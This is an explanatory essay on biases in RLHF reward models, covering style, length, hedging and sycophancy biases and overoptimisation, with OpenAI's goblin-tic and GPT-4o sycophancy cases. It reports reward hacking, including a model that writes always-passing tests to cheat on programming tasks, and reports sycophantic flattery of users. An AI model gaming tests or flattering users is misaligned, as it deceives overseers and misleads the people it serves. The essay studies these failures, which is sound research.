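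The problem persists. In a paper published in September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the Gemma model on a standard open dataset, and style still outweighed correctness. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used to score answers, had the opposite bias and did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one.

One weakness of RM-Bench is that its short answers are summaries, so a preference for the longer version may be partly a preference for useful detail. In the general-knowledge part, right answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) in the short version and 351 in the detailed one. Comparing the two detailed versions isolates the effect of Markdown because nothing else differs, but the Easy and Hard averages combine both types of comparison.

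*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer out of four. None of the benchmark's six parts varies style while holding content fixed, so a high score doesn't rule out a style bias. One part instead tests for arbitrary preferences, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and if the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct colours is no larger than the gap between right and wrong answers. The small 2025 Skywork model scored 34% on this part and the larger one 81%.

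Across 113 reward models, overall scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers. The scores only roughly predicted how well a policy would perform after training against the reward model.

### Detail and padding

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from that of correctness. The five reward models they tested were an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They also used null-space projection, which deletes a chosen direction from a network's internal activity, to try to remove the biases they found.

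A language model attempted each of a set of school maths problems 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation, which raised their average to 477 words. The team measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

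| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 84% figure must come almost entirely from the extra words. The newer models penalised the extra words, and AllenAI's ranked a short incorrect solution above a long correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues don't object to a reward model penalising wordiness unless wordiness outweighs correctness in its scores. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a small language model told to pad a solution could easily make it more confusing.

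The Skywork models seem to have the opposite bias on RM-Bench. The smallest judged 90% of pairs correctly when the right answer was more elaborate, but 55% when the wrong answer was. This is probably because RM-Bench's longer answers add detail and formatting, whereas the verbose maths solutions add words to something already complete. These models probably reward detail and formatting but penalise padding, so whether they favour a longer answer depends on what the extra length contains.

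The scores of all five models also rose with answer length in RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding a length penalty to the four newer models based on these correlations alone could make their treatment of long, correct maths solutions even worse.

### Hedging, option order and agreement

Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues took questions from four datasets and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When they hedged only the correct answer, DeBERTa ranked it above an incorrect one 9 percentage points less often, and the other reward models did so 23 to 31 points less often. On one set of maths questions, the smallest Skywork model scored the confident wrong answer above the hedged right one about three quarters of the time.

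When both answers were wrong, the reward models preferred the confident one to the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged answer 63% of the time on one set of factual questions. Preferring the direct answer is reasonable when both are right, but when both are wrong, the hedged one is better because it gives the reader some warning.

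Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label each model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on others. The correlation between a model's preferred label and whether it could answer the question ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the larger Llama-based Skywork model.

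The order of a question's options can also affect accuracy. Moving the correct option from first to last in a sentence changed accuracy on maths questions by 4 to 37 points. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, and the newer models did better when it came first. On general academic questions, the newer models' accuracy changed by only two or three points. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers in practice, so this bias may matter less than the others.

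To test agreement with users, the team added a sentence suggesting an answer, such as "I think the answer is ...". They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance couldn't explain a change of answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
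| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa favoured the user's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. AllenAI's model varied by subject, favouring 76% of wrong suggestions on maths questions but 27% on one set of factual questions. A user's opinion can be useful evidence when a reward model can't identify the right answer, but in this test the model had already ranked that answer first.

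### Resemblance to particular models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour answers that sound like a particular language model. They used ten language models to calculate the probability of each of 4,800 answers. An answer counted as typical of one model if that model assigned it a higher probability than the others did. They correlated this measure with the reward models' scores.

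The correlations were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. However, all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest would account for about 14% of the variation in the ranking of answers. Answers typical of Llama-2-7B-Chat scored lower with the larger Llama-based Skywork model (−0.21) but higher with DeBERTa (0.16).

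This is weaker evidence of bias than the hedging results because the answers differed in content as well as style. Qwen2.5 is a fairly capable model, so answers that resemble its own may simply be better. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same answer in several models' styles and compare the scores.

### How general the biases are

Agreement among the five reward models is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of them come from the same family and share a training process. But DeBERTa, an older model from a different developer, also penalised hedging and rewarded agreement with wrong suggestions. Those two biases therefore look fairly general, as does the preference for bold type and lists in Zhang and colleagues' evaluators. Biases about padding, emoji and tone can reverse from one model to another, so developers have to measure them for each model. Nearly all of these tests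 used openly available reward models, and the ones that leading AI companies use internally may behave differently.

### When a format deserves credit

A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, so a reward model isn't wrong to prefer it to the same steps in a paragraph. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's for this kind of reason. A feature has its own effect if changing it alters the ranking while the content stays the same. That effect is an error when it puts a worse answer above a better one, or when it applies regardless of what the user asked for, as when bullet points raise the score of a condolence letter. A single win rate for each format can't reveal these errors, because it averages over prompts.

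Public chatbot rankings face the same difficulty with human voters. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the site turns their votes into ratings. Its style control, which inspired the three styles in RM-Bench, adjusts the ratings for length and Markdown. The basic idea is to add a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma d)}}$$

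Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the chatbots' ratings, $d$ is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is the weight that best fits the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of the time against B, its answers are always one unit longer, and $\gamma$ is 0.3. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total advantage of about 0.41, and length accounts for 0.3 of that. If their answers were equally long, A would be expected to win only about 53% of the time.

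The adjustment treats every effect of length and formatting as irrelevant to quality. If voters preferred A's longer answers because they contained more useful information, the adjustment removes credit that A deserved.

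## Do reward-model biases come from the raters or from the training?

Both the raters and the training contribute, and the balance depends on the feature. When raters choose answers with lists more often, their choices alone don't show whether they like the lists or the content that tends to come with them. Training may also give lists more weight than those choices support. Researchers can separate these causes by showing people two answers that differ only in whether they use a list, then comparing their choices with the training data and the reward model's scores.

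| Cause of the bias | People comparing matched answers | Training data | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like lists | Prefer the list | Raters chose lists more often | Gives a bonus that matches people's preference |
| Lists accompany good content | Have no preference | Raters chose lists more often | Gives a bonus that people don't share |
| Training overweights lists | Could go either way | Raters chose lists slightly more often, or not at all | Gives a bigger bonus than the data support |

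### People and reward models judging the same answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues made this kind of comparison for length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, a general preference for its rewrites couldn't affect the comparison. Three people, four reward models and three language models judged each pair.

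The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the majority of people in about 40%, but the results varied widely by feature. Reward models and people both chose the structured version about 90% of the time. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favour jargon overall but chose it much more often than people did. They chose the sycophantic version no more often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time, but the language-model judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time.

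The 40% figure somewhat overstates the reward models' errors, because people often disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority. About 28% of the individual votes on those pairs went against the majority, so a typical rater would also have been marked wrong fairly often. This disagreement doesn't explain why the reward models favoured longer answers while people tended to prefer shorter ones. The gap between them was 26 points, and with 89 length pairs, chance could move the human figure by about ten.

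Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, looking for the source of the biases. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The researchers concluded that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

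The correlations show that reward models give higher scores to features that people, on average, slightly dislike. They are weaker evidence that training amplifies raters' preferences, because even a small bonus for a feature decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. If a reward model exactly copied a mild preference for lists, it would score the list higher every time. Its choices would then correlate with lists far more strongly than the raters' choices do, even though training had added no extra weight. A better test would compare the size of the bonus with the raters' log-odds of choosing the list.

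The opposite preferences on jargon are harder to dismiss. In the training data, raters chose the answer with more jargon slightly more than half the time, but people rejected it about four times out of five when the rest of the answer stayed the same. Jargon probably accompanied something useful in the training data, such as expert detail, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself as well. The rewritten answers may also have contained more extreme jargon than the original ones. One changed "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

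The bias toward length probably has a similar explanation. Raters often choose longer answers, but these people mostly rejected extra length when it added little. The preference for lists seems more likely to reflect what people want.

### Do raters reward agreement and confidence?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for rater bias in 15,000 preference pairs collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Together, the features predicted choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward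 model trained on the same data.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers messages that each stated one of 266 misconceptions. The workers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the false answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect ignorance more than a preference for agreement.

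Confident wording can also mislead raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of whether an answer contained errors, so asking raters to check for mistakes may not remove the bias. The penalty current reward models give to hedged answers could therefore come partly from the raters.

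More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The answers came from three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which includes the pairs that Sharma's team analysed; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

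| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with someone who is right is usually part of a good answer, so much of this preference is reasonable. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general. The raters' correct judgments would then have caused the bias. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims seem more likely to reflect a bias in the raters, although the two answers in each pair could have differed in more than agreement.

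If raters do favour agreement, an accurate reward model will copy them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what a reward model would learn from unlimited data if the Bradley-Terry model described the raters' preferences correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that raters choose a particular agreeing answer over a particular correction. The reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when

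$$\text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p} > 0$$

Because the condition averages log-odds, strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They choose it over each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but over the tenth, which is excellent, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are about −0.09, so the corrections score slightly higher on average, even though raters usually prefer the agreeing answer to each of nine of them.

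Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. People didn't rate these answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias came from the raters or from the training.

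They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, since its voters write their own prompts. But raters in Community Alignment usually wrote their own prompts too, and they slightly disfavored answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. Rating one's own prompts can't be enough on its own to produce the bias, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

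### Learning the wrong cause from correct labels

Reward models can also go wrong when the raters make no mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of robot movements for each task. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

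| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot should have minimised the distance between the spoon and the person's mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples, so the reward model learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances, which are positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A spoon at 2 centimetres then correctly scores higher than one at 10, but a spoon at −10, behind the person's head, scores higher than both. The learned reward rated the worse behaviour higher, giving 277 points to the robot trained with it and 124 to the properly trained robot.

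The labels were correct, but too few examples distinguished the signed distance from the actual distance. An animal faces the same problem when a light and a tone always arrive together. In the reaching task, a slight correlation between fast movement and reward led the robot to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved the result. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was also the one that mattered.

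Mistakes in the labels made the robots perform even worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For two kinds of imperfect labelling, it was at least as high as with perfect labels.

Hiding a real cause from the reward model also did damage. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the model's inputs, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A similar gap arises when a person rating a language model's answers looks up a fact that the reward model can't check, leaving it to score the answer by how it sounds.

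These reward models were small networks with no earlier training. A chatbot's reward model is built from a language model, and the language model's earlier training can also bias the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They then used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

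Compared with the Gemma-based reward model, the Llama-based one ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher and words about love and relationships lower. The language models they were built on differed in the same way. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a separate dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap, but a reward model based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

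The raters can't explain a difference between two reward models trained on the same choices. Such a difference resembles what Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts when two cues that always appear together start with unequal weights. If the tone starts at 0.4 and the light at 0, equal learning rates take them to 0.7 and 0.3, so the tone keeps its lead of 0.4. Christian and colleagues measured values, not style, so their experiments don't show how much of the bias towards length or lists comes from the original language model.

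### Memorising who wrote the answer

Some patterns that a reward model can learn from preference data reflect how researchers built the dataset more than what people want. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such patterns by training 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models but not of the other five. If the 20 ranked the pair correctly much more often than the five, they had probably memorised it instead of learning a rule that covered it.

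In PRISM, a dataset of answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of what the reward models memorised was which model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have relied on differences in style. They favoured answers from models that people generally liked, and memorised many of the cases where people had preferred an answer from an unpopular model. They did much worse on such cases when the pair wasn't in their training data.

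Every answer in the other dataset, an English part of Community Alignment, came from a single language model. Here the reward models did especially badly on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their choice of topics, and suspect that the reward models had learned to recognise something else about this group.

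Such clues can raise test scores. Suppose model X beats model Y in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that only recognises X's style will score 70% on new pairs from X and Y, without judging any answer's quality. If X writes both answers, its accuracy drops to 50%. If X is compared with a new model that writes like Y but beats X 70% of the time, accuracy drops to 30%. Testing on a randomly set-aside part of the original data can't reveal this, because the same models wrote the answers in both parts. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend setting aside all the answers from some models, or all the choices from some groups of people, for testing.

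They also found that the reward models relied more on length for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on, where they had memorised many of the cases in which people chose the shorter answer. They call this overgeneralising. But if people usually choose longer answers, even a well-fitted reward model should favour them when it has no better evidence, so the finding doesn't prove that the models gave length too much weight.

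The experiment probably exaggerates how much reward models memorise in normal use. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one. The extra passes lowered that accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The reward models were also small, at one billion parameters, but a smaller experiment using three-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

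A reward model that always favors one style also fails when users want different things. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on answers that varied in style but not in correctness, with prompts that called for different preferences. The best model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and picked the best of four answers 49% of the time. It is unclear from these scores whether the raters, the data or the training caused the failures. Collecting more choices from the same people about the same models' answers probably wouldn't fix them, because the new data would contain the same patterns.

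## What happens when a language model is trained to please a biased reward model?

A small bias in a reward model does limited harm when the model only compares answers that weren't written to score well on it. With the earlier weight of 0.41 per extra sentence, an ordinary answer that is one sentence longer than its rival has a predicted win rate of 60% instead of 50%. But a policy in training can add five sentences and raise its predicted win rate to about 88%.

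Training also makes the rewarded feature more common. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a feature adds $b$ to the score and has no connection with anything else that affects it, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by $e^{\beta b}$. A feature that starts in 1% of answers and adds 0.41 to the score would spread like this:

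| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | Answers with the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 97% |

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so even a tiny bonus for a spurious feature decides between candidates that would otherwise tie. If 1% of answers have the feature, the chance that at least one candidate has it is 15% with 16 candidates and 92% with 256.

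Optimisation can't amplify a behaviour the policy never produces, and it can also reduce unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts containing a user's mistake by whether the reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average than corrections. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The average score predicts the effect less reliably under strong optimisation, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can then determine the outcome.

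### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation means pushing a learned score so far that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of paid human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

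For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gain} = a\,d - c\,d^2$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the policy normally writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2c)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, $d = a/c$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then found that it also held at 60,000.

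Random errors in the scores don't easily explain the fall in quality. If the errors are well behaved and unrelated to quality, choosing answers with higher scores still raises quality, but by less than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data, and gave length as an example. Suppose people value each of the first five extra sentences at 0.41 and dislike every later one by the same amount. A reward model trained only on short answers will predict that an answer with ten extra sentences wins 98% of the time, even though those sentences add no value overall.

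A reward model can pass a test on ordinary answers and still make a policy worse when the policy is trained to maximise its score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a policy with three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a quality of 0.4 and appears only 2% of the time, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs would include the third answer, so a test would rarely expose the problem. But strong optimisation would make the policy give that answer nearly every time, and average quality would drop from 0.74 to 0.4.

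Not every flawed reward model produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour something the policy can produce more of.

### Evidence from current models

Overoptimisation remains a problem with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of up to four billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score it could achieve. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

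This growth is so slow that, by this rule, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact figure is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest reward model's results almost as well and gives 150 million. In either case, more data allows only slightly stronger optimisation. The labels came from a model and the team selected answers without training a policy, so the rule still needs testing with human labels and full RLHF.

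In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained only on a reward model's score picked up verbal tics. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt had asked for. The share of the policy's reasoning that named the online forum the writing prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%.

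The problem remains without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.

### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a tic of this kind through several generations of ChatGPT. After users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

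Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

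OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model produced during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Creature metaphors had presumably been a reasonable sign of playful writing, and the reward favored the metaphors themselves. The percentage measures how widespread the bias was, but not how much mentioning a creature raised the score.

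The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without those instructions. The same network writes both kinds of answer, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one set of instructions can make them more likely under others.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of spread in small open models. The researchers trained the models on answers containing the word "goblin", always under one fixed instruction, then tested them under others. When the training instruction was to be a helpful assistant, one model mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that instruction and in about 50% under the others. The habit tended to spread less when the training instruction was more distinctive. It spread further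 when the model's internal activity under the training instruction was closer to its normal activity, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models tested.

These models learned from examples of goblin answers, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward. But Zhao and colleagues saw similar spreading when they used reinforcement learning. Their model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing a test that always passed. It cheated 50% of the time under the instruction it had trained with and 54% under one that forbade cheating.

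### Why the goblins outlived their cause

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, both overall and when GPT-5.4 wasn't using the Nerdy personality.

GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that learns from such examples starts out with the habit, even if no reward still favours it.

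OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. So it instructed Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. It is less clear how much of the later spread came from shared weights and how much from reused answers, because OpenAI did not report training a model with the reward but without the reused answers, or the reverse. The two routes may also reinforce each other. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit under its default instructions and then trained it on the habit under a different instruction, the habit spread almost everywhere. With this first step, the average gap in goblin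 use between the trained instruction and the others fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

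OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

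A modest change in how a combined reward weights its signals can reverse which answers it favours. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the answer loses 0.4 points overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, it gains 0.2 points, and training then favours flattery.

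OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are a plausible cause, since people sometimes reward agreement, but these posts don't establish how much the data contributed. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

OpenAI's testing missed the problem for a related reason. The company gave the update to a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Asking users whether they like a model won't show whether it pleases them too much. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

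The two cases probably involve different errors. Goblins were a spurious correlate of playfulness. In the GPT-4o case, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have accurately recorded what people liked at that moment, but this was a poor guide to what was good for them.

### A loop through the training data

If a policy's answers become training data for the next model, each new model can start where the last one finished. Suppose, in the idealised form of RLHF above, that each new policy first learns to imitate the previous one's answers exactly and then gets fairly mild optimisation, with $\beta$ at 5. The 0.41 bonus then raises the share of answers with the feature from 1% to 7% in the first generation, 38% in the second and 83% in the third.

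Suppose also that engineers discover the bias after the second generation and remove it completely. The third generation still has the feature in 38% of its answers, because a neutral reward does not train the policy to use it less. To reduce it, engineers have to penalize the feature or remove it from the training examples. Skinner explained his pigeons' rituals by a similar loop, in which a bird that turned more often was more likely to be turning when food arrived, which reinforced the turning.

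Filtering the examples works only for habits that somebody has noticed, and some habits may not be visible in the examples. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which were scored by a copy of the same model with a preference for a particular animal. In 17 of 46 usable versions of the experiment, training on the scores shifted the model's own preference towards the judge's animal, compared with a model whose judge preferred a different animal. The effects were small, and the team detected none when the judge came from a different family of models.

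### When fresh labels break the loop

The obvious response is to have people compare the policy's new answers and train the reward model on their choices. This can work well because an optimised policy produces the cases that the old data lacked. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones were thorough. Given one of each, raters who choose the more thorough answer, and choose at random when there is no difference, would pick the long one 80% of the time. Once the policy has padded every thin answer, only 44% of the long answers are thorough, while all of the few remaining short ones are. The same raters now pick the long answer 22% of the time.

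A reward model trained only on the new labels would therefore penalise length, and the next policy might cut useful detail. If the model were trained on equal numbers of old and new comparisons between a long and a short answer, the long answer would win 51% of them, so length would get almost no weight.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also found that keeping the old labels worked best. They ran four rounds of labelling and training with small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to provide the labels. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when they pooled the labels from every round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, with a little overoptimisation remaining. Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an overoptimised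 one often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model.

Fresh labels do much less when the raters share the bias. If people choose agreeable answers 60% of the time, another million choices will only confirm the weight of 0.41 on agreement. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in their own experiments, where the gold model's judgement was correct by definition, whereas real raters can choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

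Labels can also come too late to be informative. When 98% of a policy's stories contain the word "galactic", only about 4% of random pairs differ on it, and the remaining pairs provide no evidence about whether the word deserves credit. Collecting labels before the word becomes so common, or comparing the new policy's answers with an older one's, would produce many more useful pairs.

Some faults don't show up in a single comparison. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so thousands of raters who each see it once may reasonably prefer the answer that contains it. Users were bothered by seeing goblins repeatedly, but a label on one pair of answers doesn't record how often the same joke appears elsewhere.

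## How can reward-model biases be reduced, and why do repairs fail?

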